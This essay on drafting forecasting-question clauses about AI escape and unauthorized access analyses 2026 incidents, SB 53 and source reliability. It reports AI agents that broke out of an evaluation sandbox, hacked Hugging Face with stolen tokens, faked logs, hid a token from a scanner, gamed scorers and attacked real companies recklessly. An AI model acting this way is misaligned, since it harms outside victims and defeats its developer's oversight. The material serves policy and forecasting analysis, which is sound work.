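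Some forecasting questions already depend on ownership or consent. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* question on self-replication requires copies on at least 50 devices, at least 10 of which must belong to a different person or company. Its fine print explains that 50 infected devices would not be enough if 41 had the same owner. Ownership is easier to check than consent but less precise. An experiment on machines lent by ten laboratories could satisfy the rule. The rule would also exclude a model that spread through a single company's network without permission. Manifold's *When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent?* uses consent instead. The "user" is the user of the new hardware, and the author points out that a controlled demonstration of an AI virus would not count because that user would have intended it.

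The sample sentence needs to define "affected," because almost anything a model does online affects somebody's server, if only by adding a line to a log. A workable definition is that an AI system affects a computer system when, without the owner's permission, it runs code there, reads private data, changes or deletes data, or uses somebody else's account. This excludes ordinary posts on public websites, including those in the requested escape and probably the GitHub post. An author who wants to include them can add "or publishes material there against its developer's instructions."

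The words "that use of it" also matter when an owner agreed to a test but not to what the model did with the owner's systems. On July 19, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents in OpenAI's research environment used a publicly known Linux flaw to take over the machine beneath their part of Artifactory, then moved through connected systems. Agents in a separate evaluation run, using a different unreleased model, regained administrator access to Artifactory with material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI says the intrusion also gave the agents administrator control of a cluster in its cloud service, where they created public entry points that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI owned all of these systems and had agreed to the evaluation, so an exclusion for systems whose owner had "agreed to the test" would remove the episode. Yet a model that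 takes control of its developer's own computers is close to the plain meaning of escaping the developer's control. The longer wording does not exclude the episode, because OpenAI had not agreed to that use of its cluster.

The same wording resolves the ROME case. Alibaba had not agreed to let the agent mine cryptocurrency on its training machines, so it doesn't matter who owned the address at the end of the tunnel.

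The clause should also state how to treat an event when ownership or consent is unclear. Because the clause is an exclusion, the natural default is to count the event unless the evidence shows that every affected system was part of the test. A cautious resolver might assume the opposite if the default isn't stated.

### Results on the seven cases

In the table, "excluded" means the sample sentence removes the case, "kept" means the case can still count, and "disputed" means two careful resolvers could disagree. The effect column uses the definition of "affected" given above, and the instruction column uses the sample sentence without the extra sentence about particular systems.

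| Case | Place | Purpose | Instruction | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The blackmail test | Excluded | Excluded | Kept | Excluded | Excluded |
| The requested escape | Excluded | Excluded, though the posts are disputed | Breakout excluded; posts kept | Excluded | Excluded |
| The GitHub post | Excluded | Kept | Kept | Disputed; the model was in limited internal use | Excluded, unless posting counts |
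| The Hugging Face breach | Excluded | Disputed | Kept | Disputed; one of the two models was on sale | Kept |
| The Claude break-ins | Excluded | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Kept |
| The AISI incident | Excluded | Disputed | Kept | Disputed | Kept |
| The ROME tunnel | Disputed; it happened in training | Kept | Kept | Excluded | Kept |

How the instruction rule applies to the GitHub post is less certain than it appears in the table, because the benchmark's instructions, which the model followed instead of OpenAI's, were also written by people. A resolver should probably give priority to the developer's instruction, and the clause could state this.

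Exclusion by place gives the most predictable answers, but nearly all of them are NO. Exclusion by effect is almost as predictable, and it separates the two arranged scenes from the four cases in which an AI system acted on computers without their owners' permission. It is the best of the five for most questions about real-world events, and it works even better when combined with the instruction rule, which deals with criminals who use AI as a tool.

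### Requiring a crossed barrier

Excluding tests by their effect does not rule out the Claude break-ins or the AISI incident, because the targets were real people and companies. But neither is an escape in the ordinary sense, since in both the model used internet access that was already available to it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the two incidents because the access was accidental in the first and deliberate in the second.

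The event definition in a question about escape, rather than the exclusion, must therefore also require that the model crossed a barrier meant to hold it. The requirement could read, "The AI system reached the affected system by getting past a working technical control that its developer or tester had put in place to contain it."

The end of that sentence specifies whose barrier it is, because a break-in usually gets past some barrier of the victim's. The Claude models exploited weak passwords and, in one incident, used SQL injection, which makes a website's database run an attacker's commands. These acts would satisfy a clause that only required a model to "bypass security controls", even though the controls were there to keep intruders out of a company, not to contain an AI.

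The control must also be working. Anthropic's prompt falsely told the models that they had no internet access, and the testers believed it, so a forecaster could argue that the models crossed an "intended" barrier. The word "technical" rules out this argument, because telling a model that it is offline does not stop it from going online. The word "working" rules out a firewall that somebody forgot to switch on.

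The word "by" links the breakout to the harm, and OpenAI's account of May 26 shows why that is necessary. By that date, some agents had got online through a flaw in Artifactory. Other agents had internet access through WebCache, a service OpenAI provided for controlled browsing, and used strangers' exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. Without "by", a resolver could combine the first group's breakout with the second group's misuse of other people's accounts and declare an escape that no agent had carried out.

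The July breach passes this test, and the evidence is unusually good. OpenAI reports that on July 9 its network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then got out by exploiting Artifactory. So the control was working, and the agent got around it. The clause should also count agents together when one uses a way out that another found. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, and it would be unreasonable to require that the same agent was the first to get online and the first to run code at Hugging Face.

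Requiring a barrier would make the question resolve NO on the Claude break-ins and the AISI incident, and perhaps on the ROME tunnel, since Alibaba's team does not explain what the agent got past. Whether that is a drawback depends on what the question writer wants to measure. Anthropic at first treated its three incidents mainly as an operational failure, while the Institute for Security and Technology sees the same underlying dynamic in them as in the OpenAI breach. A single question cannot satisfy both views, so it is better to ask one about escape that requires the barrier, and another about unauthorized access to outsiders' systems that keeps the same exclusion by effect but drops the barrier. A forecaster who thinks careless testing is the main danger could then give the second a much higher probability than the first.

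### Two Manifold questions that exclude tests

Manifold's question on restricted systems is based on a risk described by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Its rules combine three of the five forms. They exclude red-team tests on "fake or fully simulated systems", which is close to an exclusion by effect. They also rule out breaches that a person explicitly requested, and they count only "a deployed AI system", defined as one "used in the real world, not just a lab demo".

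The simulation exclusion and the instruction rule both handle the Hugging Face breach well. Hugging Face's servers were real, so the exclusion does not apply. The instruction rule depends on whether people told the AI to break into "those systems", meaning the ones it actually entered, so OpenAI's instruction to hack something else makes no difference. However, the deployment requirement may still disqualify the breach. The exclusion covers only simulated systems, presumably so that a test that reached real ones could count, but the deployment requirement rules out such a test if the model is not yet in use.

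The exclusion has an exception for tests that an official body later treats as a genuine breach of real restrictions. The exception can rarely help, because official recognition would lift the exclusion but a model under test would still not count as a deployed system. It matters only if somebody tests a deployed system on simulated targets and an official body then decides that the breach was real. The exclusion would not have covered the Claude break-ins, because the models broke into real systems. The break-ins still look like the sort of event the author had in mind for the exception, since the models were told they were in a simulation.

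It is also unclear what an official body has to do to "treat" a test as a breach. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is an entry in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body. The stated reason for its label is that a malfunction "during testing" led directly to a cyberattack. A resolver should not accept the entry as an official finding, even though it may seem to meet the exception, because the summary is AI-generated and the page carries a warning not to report its information as the official views of the OECD or its members.

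The simplest fix is to delete the word "deployed." If it was meant to exclude laboratory demonstrations, the exclusion for simulated systems already does that. The question would still be demanding, because the target must be something like a power grid's control system or a private store of dangerous hacking tools. Forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether Hugging Face's private files qualify.

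Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* excludes tests through a condition on how the model was trained. It resolves YES if a major AI (one close to the state of the art) that was "not trained to cause harm" causes or attempts significant harm and this becomes public. It would not count if a student deliberately trained an AI to break out of toy sandboxes and it did so, even if it then broke out of a real sandbox at Amazon's cloud service. The author explains that the question is about AI systems that develop harmful goals by themselves, not ones that are merely more capable than their makers expected.

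This is an exclusion by purpose, applied to training instead of testing, and it has the same gap. If a model trained to escape toy sandboxes then got into a real cloud system, the incident would be serious for everyone else on that system, but the clause would exclude it. The author openly accepts this gap because the question is about motives. In a question about containment, the same clause would exclude one of the more likely ways for containment to fail.

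The Hugging Face breach would probably pass. Wijk and colleagues understand that the research model was not built to demonstrate dangerous tendencies, and OpenAI says it trained the model for persistence and for working with other agents. But OpenAI found that training had rewarded some agents for cheating and for breaking into parts of their surroundings. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. In one sense, OpenAI had accidentally trained the model to break in. The word "deliberately" appears in the student example but not in the main rule, which reads only "not trained to cause harm". Adding it to the main rule would prevent a dispute over accidental rewards.

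A forecaster holding NO would have a better argument from the author's remark about harmful goals, because the agents were still trying to pass a test. But the main rule does not mention goals, and the author says "attempts" will be interpreted liberally, so YES seems the better reading if the harm was significant. The AISI incident could count for the same reason, although its worst attacks failed. The blackmail test would not count, because the author's example of blackmail requires a chatbot "with the ability to follow through", and Claude Opus 4 threatened a fictional engineer.

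### Two Metaculus questions on unauthorized access

Metaculus has two questions whose titles closely fit the events of July 2026. *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), question 34397, opened in May 2025, and its full title ends with "outside its designated environment". In November 2025, the estimate from its 16 forecasters was November 20, 2028. Question 16014 asks whether an AI system will "be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access to another computer system before 2033". Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* copies that question's title and some of its background, which explains "independently" as "without human guidance".

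Searches found neither the fine print of these two questions nor any record of whether or how Metaculus resolved them after July 2026. The only resolution found was for Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024), which used the wording of question 16014 but ended at the start of 2025. It resolved NO, in line with its forecasters' 5% probability of YES. Because it resolved long before the test cases of 2026, it does not show how Metaculus would treat a breach that began in an evaluation.

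On their titles alone, both questions should resolve YES on the Hugging Face breach, since neither title excludes tests. They differ on other cases. In one, "outside its designated environment" works like a loose version of the barrier requirement. The Claude models had no barrier to cross, but their testers had assigned them a closed exercise, so the companies they entered were outside the designated environment. AISI deliberately included the internet in its agents' environment, so a forecaster could argue that they never left it. Question 16014 depends instead on what "guidance" means. A person gave each agent its task, but nobody directed the attack. If a task counts as guidance, almost no AI agent in ordinary use could qualify.

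The words "be reported to have" also make question 16014 partly about reports. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it said that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack "end to end". That report might have satisfied the literal wording of the title five days before OpenAI disclosed that the agents had come from its own evaluation. But nobody had yet connected the agents to OpenAI, and a human criminal might have launched them, so a resolver who accepted the first report would have been right partly by luck.

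A writer can avoid the need for an exclusion by asking about a known event. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July...* asks whether the agents behind the Hugging Face breach will be confirmed to have taken OpenAI model weights (its 14 forecasters put the chance at 7%). Because the question names the breach and covers only what the agents took, it doesn't matter whether the breach began in a test.

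## California's exclusion for evaluations and the Hugging Face breach

California's lawmakers wrote an exclusion for evaluations before anyone knew what the first serious incident would look like, as question writers must. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It gives developers of the largest AI models 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" they discover. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, reporters, lawyers and officials had to work out whether the breach qualified.

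The law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | Harm required | Does the breach fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | No |
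| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| Deception of the developer by a frontier model | None | Disputed |

Only the deception category could cover the breach, because nobody was hurt. It applies only when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and does so "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The model's conduct must also demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk.

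An earlier draft of the bill was broader. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments made to satisfy opponents limited certain categories, presumably those for model weights and loss of control, to incidents that "actually result in harm". Without the injury requirement, the argument about the breach might have been only about what "loss of control" means.

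### Deception of the developer

Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied the definition to the breach within days of OpenAI's disclosure, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the legal research group LawAI. They thought the agents may have deceived OpenAI, since the agents got around its restrictions and tried to finish its test with stolen information. But they also thought it could be argued that the agents had simply used every available means to solve the task. Public reports did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

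Later evidence makes deception easier to argue. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log is clearly deceptive, but the law also requires that the deception serve to subvert "controls or monitoring". Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to fool the automatic scorer. If an agent faked a log only to fool the scorer, a lawyer could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor.

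The law also requires that the model deceive its developer. The rigged dataset file and the stolen login tokens were used against Hugging Face, not OpenAI. The attack on Artifactory defeated one of OpenAI's controls, but exploiting a software flaw doesn't clearly deceive anyone. The case in which a model disguised a login token to get it past OpenAI's scanner fits this requirement better than the most damaging acts in the breach, although OpenAI reports no harm from it.

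### Two readings of the exclusion

San Francisco public broadcaster KQED reports in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local similarly describes reportable incidents as happening "outside of an evaluation". On this reading, the breach is not reportable, because OpenAI calls the July runs evaluations.

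Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably did not apply. The law excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking skill on a specific task in a controlled environment and, as far as they knew, not to produce an attack on a real company.

The phrase "this behavior" allows both readings because it doesn't name the behavior. In the law's sentence, it refers to deceiving the developer to subvert the developer's controls, which ExploitGym was not designed to elicit. But a reader who knows that a hacking test led to a hack may take "this behavior" to mean hacking, and then the exclusion seems to fit exactly. The word "context" adds to the confusion because it suggests that anything an agent does during an evaluation is part of the evaluation's context, whether or not the testers planned it.

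Arnold and Llerena's reading is better, because excluding every evaluation would leave the words "designed to elicit this behavior" with no purpose. KQED's reading would also leave some of the earlier episodes unresolved. OpenAI calls the May 26 run, in which agents misused strangers' tokens, an "unrelated research workload", so the exclusion would not cover it on either reading, and the answer would depend on the deception and risk conditions.

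### Materially increased catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

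The breach resembles two of these, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction and got around OpenAI's controls. Arnold and Llerena still consider the risk condition the hardest to meet. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so it was far from the disasters in the definition. They accept that autonomous hacking makes an AI system's actions potentially more serious, but point out that most improvements in AI capability do the same.

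An advocate of reporting could reply that the legal test is whether an incident "demonstrates" increased risk, not whether it caused harm. A near miss can reveal a danger, and Arnold and Llerena themselves call the breach the first known autonomous cyber incident involving systems not yet available to the public. However, the law doesn't specify the baseline for measuring the increase in risk. It could be the previous model, the developer's earlier estimate of the danger, or a world without the model. Two officials who agreed on every fact could choose different baselines and disagree about whether the risk had increased.

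### The state's answer and the lack of a general duty to disclose

California said that OpenAI did not have to report the breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", but did not say which condition was not met, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, then listed possible thresholds, including computing power, deaths and injuries, and a billion dollars in damage. Neither of them mentioned the evaluation exclusion in that exchange, so the decision doesn't show whether KQED or Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion correctly.

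The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make developers report "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". Mission Local reported that the law did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta either, or one in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach.

Snow acknowledged that the state knew about the summer's incidents through voluntary disclosure. KQED reports that no rule currently requires public disclosure of such events, although California does require companies to disclose when hackers breach their data. If a model's escape doesn't meet SB 53's definition, the developer may therefore have no duty under that law to tell anyone.

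Even a reportable incident might stay secret. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, and from January 2027 the office will produce only an annual summary that combines the reports and removes names. When Bauer-Kahan asked whether the office had received any reports, Snow answered without giving a number. A resolver might therefore be unable to answer a question about whether a developer will file an SB 53 report.

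### Other states, Congress and the European Union

Arnold and Llerena say that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so the same dispute could arise in all three states. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The 72 hours can start as soon as a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The reports are exempt from public disclosure. Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

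In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI's wording covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's private data. This wording does not require deception or catastrophic risk, and it would include the Hugging Face breach and the Claude break-ins. It would not include the blackmail test, which had no real victim.

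The proposal may also benefit OpenAI commercially. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, argues that the cost of monitoring could protect large developers from smaller competitors, but accepts that the safeguards may still be necessary. This possible advantage is a reason to examine who would have to comply, but it doesn't make OpenAI's description of an incident less clear.

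The problem with SB 53 appears to remain. California's legislative session has closed, and in November *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen et al., 2026) still listed getting enough information about serious incidents to the government as something California needs to do. SB 53 requires an annual review, starting by January 2027, of its definitions of which models and developers it applies to, but the review does not cover what counts as a critical safety incident.

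In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would make reporting less dependent on harm. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) identifies it as H.R. 9925, which members of both parties introduced on July 23. Three of its four reporting triggers require no harm: unauthorized access to model weights, deception of the developer outside a test designed to elicit it, and loss of control. The developer would have to report within 72 hours if any one of the four triggers were met.

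The loss-of-control trigger would probably cover the Hugging Face breach, but people could dispute this. Under the narrow definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a breach that OpenAI could stop would not count. In August, the breach prompted a sponsor of the bill to try to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

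The European Union's AI Act raises a similar dispute. The Next Web (2026) reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers tests like OpenAI's. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It is debatable whether a test planned for a sandbox becomes a real-world test when the agents get out. The exemption may also fit the unreleased research model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission nevertheless planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

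### Lessons for a question writer

The simplest way to improve California's wording is to replace "this behavior" with a description of the behavior. A question about break-ins could exclude an event "if the testers' plan, written before the event, called for the AI system to enter the particular computers that it entered." A resolver could then compare the plan with the list of affected computers. OpenAI's plan called for attacks on test software, so the breach would still count. The plan has to predate the event so that a developer cannot broaden it afterwards.

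An author should also avoid joining several contestable conditions with "and". Arnold and Llerena thought the breach might meet some of the conditions in the deception definition, but were much less sure that it met all of them. A forecaster holding NO would need to win only one of the three arguments about deception, the purpose of the test and catastrophic risk.

Joining conditions with "and" causes fewer problems when a resolver can check each one. OpenAI's proposed wording requires that an agent got past a company's security and read private data, both of which can usually be checked in server logs. Logs can't show whether catastrophic risk materially increased, so an author who cares about that should make it a separate question.

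SB 53 also covers only "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. At the August hearing, Kyla Guru of Anthropic said that one model involved in the company's own incidents was not a frontier model. SB 53 would not require Anthropic to report a break-in by that model, however much harm it did. A question writer who uses the term should decide whether an escape by a smaller model counts.

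Arnold and Llerena also criticize the law for requiring knowledge that often only an investigation can provide. A developer may not know whether its model was deceptive until it has studied the incident, yet it has to answer that question to decide whether it must report the incident. Resolvers face a similar problem with less access to the evidence. A clause should specify what happens if a condition remains unknown. It should also have the resolver state which condition decided the outcome, since Snow's brief answer left forecasters with nothing to apply to the next case.

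A reporting law is a limited model for a resolution clause because its purpose is to inform the government. California asks for little more than a date, a short description and the reasons an incident qualifies, so an unnecessary report takes a developer little effort, while a missing one may leave officials unaware of a danger. Arnold and Llerena therefore suggest reporting events that are unexpected or that indicate advanced capabilities in areas such as hacking. Those criteria make sense for a law but would define an escape poorly, because a false alarm gives forecasters the wrong score just as a missed event does, and they cannot predict what a resolver will find unexpected.

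Legislators can also amend a law for future incidents after one exposes a gap, but a question writer who changed the rules after the breach would be unfair to everyone who had forecast under the old ones. A resolver also shouldn't treat California's decision as evidence that no escape took place. Snow was addressing whether OpenAI had to report to the state, and the agents could have escaped without triggering that requirement.

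## Ranking technical reports, official findings and news

Once a question defines the event and its exclusions, the resolver has to decide which account to believe. On August 4, 2026, AISI published its report on the hacking exercises in which agents had acted against real people, and stressed that no model had escaped its sandbox. A day later, The Next Web covered the report under the headline *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026). A resolver who saw only that headline would think AISI had announced an escape.

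A source hierarchy determines which document prevails when two conflict. It should list and rank the kinds of document that count, and specify what the resolver should do if a publisher revises a document or the highest-ranked kind never appears.

### Why technical reports should rank above news

The exclusions and the barrier requirement depend on test conditions that news stories often omit. Technical reports usually include them because their purpose is to explain what went wrong.

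Digital Health Insights, a health technology news site, wrote that Anthropic had reported its models "had escaped testing environments". Anthropic had actually reported that no model deliberately tried to escape and that the models went online through an open path. A resolver who relied on the news site would probably find that the models had crossed a barrier, but one who relied on Anthropic would find that there was none.

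News stories can also get numbers wrong. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* refers to "two autonomous OpenAI agents" and names the two models, although each model was running as many agents at once. A month later, the newspaper's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gave the higher figure. The earlier story also reports that an agent was inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days before the attack, but that was roughly how long the attack on those systems lasted. The newspaper may not be entirely to blame for this mistake, since Hugging Face later corrected its own wording on duration.

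A resolver can confirm that a news story is accurate only by opening the document it describes, and after that no longer needs the story. This is true even of accurate stories such as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), which mentions the tests in its headline and gives AISI's count of 19 actions.

Ranking technical reports first gives a developer a large say in whether its own model escaped. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's 37-page report leaves out the prompt the company gave the agents, which an instruction exclusion depends on. The 91-page report by Wijk and colleagues partly fills that gap by describing the task instructions. A hierarchy should therefore put victims, testers and outside investigators on the same level as the developer.

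### A ranking by what the author examined

| Rank | Kind of document | What it can settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A technical report or official finding by a body that examined the original records | The test conditions and what the model did | The author may have a reputation to protect |
| 2 | A first statement by the developer, tester or victim | That something happened, and roughly when | The investigation is still under way |
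| 3 | Original news reporting based on documents or named witnesses | Facts that the bodies involved have not published | The outlet may have seen only part of the evidence |
| None | Stories that repeat other stories, incident database entries, AI-generated summaries | Nothing by themselves, though they help a resolver find the originals | Errors spread from one to the next |

Official findings share the first row with technical reports because a government's name on a document doesn't show what its authors examined. AISI ran its own tests and read the transcripts. California's Office of Emergency Services decided only whether OpenAI owed it a report, and the OECD's entry on the breach is an AI-generated summary. Court documents vary in the same way. A judge's finding after hearing evidence belongs in the first row, while a complaint shows only what one side alleges.

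### How the primary sources changed

Even top-ranked documents can be wrong. On July 30, Anthropic called its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure," the harness being the software that runs a model during a test. It reasoned that the models had believed prompts telling them they were in a simulation.

In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation after rerunning the models from points partway through the incidents with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the signs of a real target became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. Anthropic now finds two kinds of misalignment in the incidents: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's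 beliefs based only on what Claude said about them.

The July report had also presented the internal research model's behavior as somewhat reassuring, because the model stopped once it recognized that its target was real. In most of the reruns, that model kept attacking, so Anthropic now thinks the stop may have been luck.

Anthropic's account of the actions themselves changed much less. The main new fact was the fourth incident, which Anthropic found in transcripts its first search had missed.

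Hugging Face had to correct its account of another company's systems. Its July timeline said that the agents had used a test environment on the infrastructure of an outside provider, which turned out to be Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face "quietly updated" the post on July 29 to make clear that the agents had not compromised Modal's infrastructure. They had got in through an address that one of Modal's customers had left open to the internet.

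*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) lists other corrections. Hugging Face softened its description of five customer datasets, now saying only that they appeared to be connected to test answers. It also clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's use of the benchmark.

OpenAI's changes were mostly additions. In dated updates to its July 21 statement, OpenAI identified Artifactory as the way out and described the unreleased model as an internal prototype. The original statement said that OpenAI's security team discovered the activity internally, which was true but incomplete. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had gone public, and nobody connected the two until July 20. The link became clear when OpenAI found stolen credentials and Hugging Face recognized two that it had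 already replaced.

### Let sources settle the facts and definitions settle the labels

The first drafting rule is that resolvers should use primary sources to establish what happened and the question's own definitions to classify it. If a question had asked whether "a misaligned AI system" would break into a company's computers, a resolver who deferred to Anthropic would have answered NO in July and YES in September, even though no new break-in occurred between those dates. A question about whether an AI system ran commands on a computer without its owner's permission would have resolved YES on both dates.

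The same applies to a label that favors NO. If the question requires an agent to cross a barrier, the AISI incident resolves NO because no agent tried to break out of the sandbox. AISI's statement that it was not an escape should not affect the resolution.

A single developer can also describe the same incident in different ways. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The technical report published the same day calls those actions a byproduct of attempts to solve the evaluations. Both descriptions can be true, but forecasters on opposite sides of a dispute could each cite the one that helps their case.

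This rule works best when the definition uses facts that leave records. Among other distinctions, Dubach separates claims about the breach that named evidence confirms from those that are a source's interpretation of its evidence. Server logs can confirm that an agent ran code, but any claim about what the agent believed is an interpretation, and further research may not settle it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI incident in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated, and often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A resolver deciding whether the model "knew" its targets were real could cite this study for either answer.

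### Use the latest version published before resolution

The second drafting rule is that the latest version published before resolution should prevail. Without it, a resolver may treat the first report as final. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* column describes this happening on the betting site Kalshi, in a question about how many people watched the Oscars. The rules required a figure from a major news source. The New York Times published one minutes after the ceremony and a higher one the next day. Kalshi used the first figure because it technically met the rules, and the people who had bet on the correct number lost.

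"Version" has to include later documents by the same body. Anthropic corrected a detail in its July post on August 3, but published its new diagnosis in a separate document. A resolver who checked only the July post could miss the diagnosis.

The latest version of a source can also be wrong. Astral Codex Ten describes a Polymarket question on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, which relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. A few hours before resolution, somebody changed the map to show a Russian capture that had not happened. Polymarket resolved YES, the change disappeared, and the institute called it "unapproved". A clause should let the resolver ignore a revision that its publisher has disowned, and a waiting period gives the publisher time to disown it.

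A revision need not come with a dated explanation, as long as the resolver can establish what changed and when. Hugging Face keeps a public edit history of its blog on GitHub, which Dubach used to trace several of the corrections. Dubach argues that organizations should always provide a dated explanation, because it preserves what they knew and when. But requiring one for resolution would have excluded Hugging Face's quiet but correct revision about Modal.

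### When primary sources disagree

When sources conflict, it is better to prefer whoever had the most direct access to records of the disputed fact than to use a fixed order, such as developer first and victim second. That is usually the system's owner for what happened on a system, and whoever ran the test for its instructions and containment. A fixed order would often favor the less informed source. OpenAI knew that its agents had got out through Artifactory, a product Hugging Face did not name in its timeline, while Hugging Face knew which of its datasets the agents had opened.

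Under this rule, a developer's report is sometimes secondhand. OpenAI's account of the AISI incident is based on what AISI told the company, so AISI's account should take precedence if the two differ about the setup.

Where outside investigators and the developer examined the same records, a resolver should follow the investigators, since they have less to protect. But Wijk and colleagues worked from transcripts that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or set out to verify it. They differ from OpenAI's first statement on the agents' main motive, and a resolver should probably follow them there because they had read the agents' reasoning. It is still best to avoid questions that depend on motive.

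The Modal episode shows why a resolver shouldn't just count documents. Modal says in *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* that its platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way". Hugging Face's correction uses nearly the same words, and OpenAI's technical report quotes Modal. Much of the agreement among these documents may rest on Modal's check of its own systems. Modal is the right body to ask about its platform, so the resolver can accept the finding, but should not treat the documents as three independent confirmations.

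Modal says its customer's application was designed to run code submitted by anyone on the internet. OpenAI says its agent exploited the application to gain full control inside the customer's container, the sealed-off space where the application ran. Both can be right, so whether the agent acted "without the owner's permission" depends on whether letting anyone run code in the application counts as permission. The question's definition of unauthorized access has to settle this.

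### "Consensus of credible reporting" and other wordings

Many Polymarket questions resolve on "a consensus of credible reporting". This works well for events that reporters can observe and describe in the same terms, but badly when the dispute is about a word. Astral Codex Ten recounts a question on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. Most outlets at first declined to call his jacket a suit, but some later used the word for similar outfits. The voters who settle Polymarket's disputes switched sides several times before deciding on NO. "Escape" would cause the same problem, since many outlets use it for incidents in which no model crossed a barrier.

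Precise definitions can also cause disputes. Another Polymarket question asked whether the United States would invade Venezuela. In January 2026, American forces bombed the country and captured its president, and the US government announced that it would "run the country". The fine print defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", and Polymarket resolved NO. Bettors who had relied on the title felt cheated. Polymarket was right to follow its definition, but the title should have matched it, and the definition depended on intent, which is hard to establish. A question titled "Will an AI escape?" would run the same risk if its fine print required the AI to cross a barrier. The title "Will an AI break through its containment and enter an outsider's computers?" would make that requirement clear.

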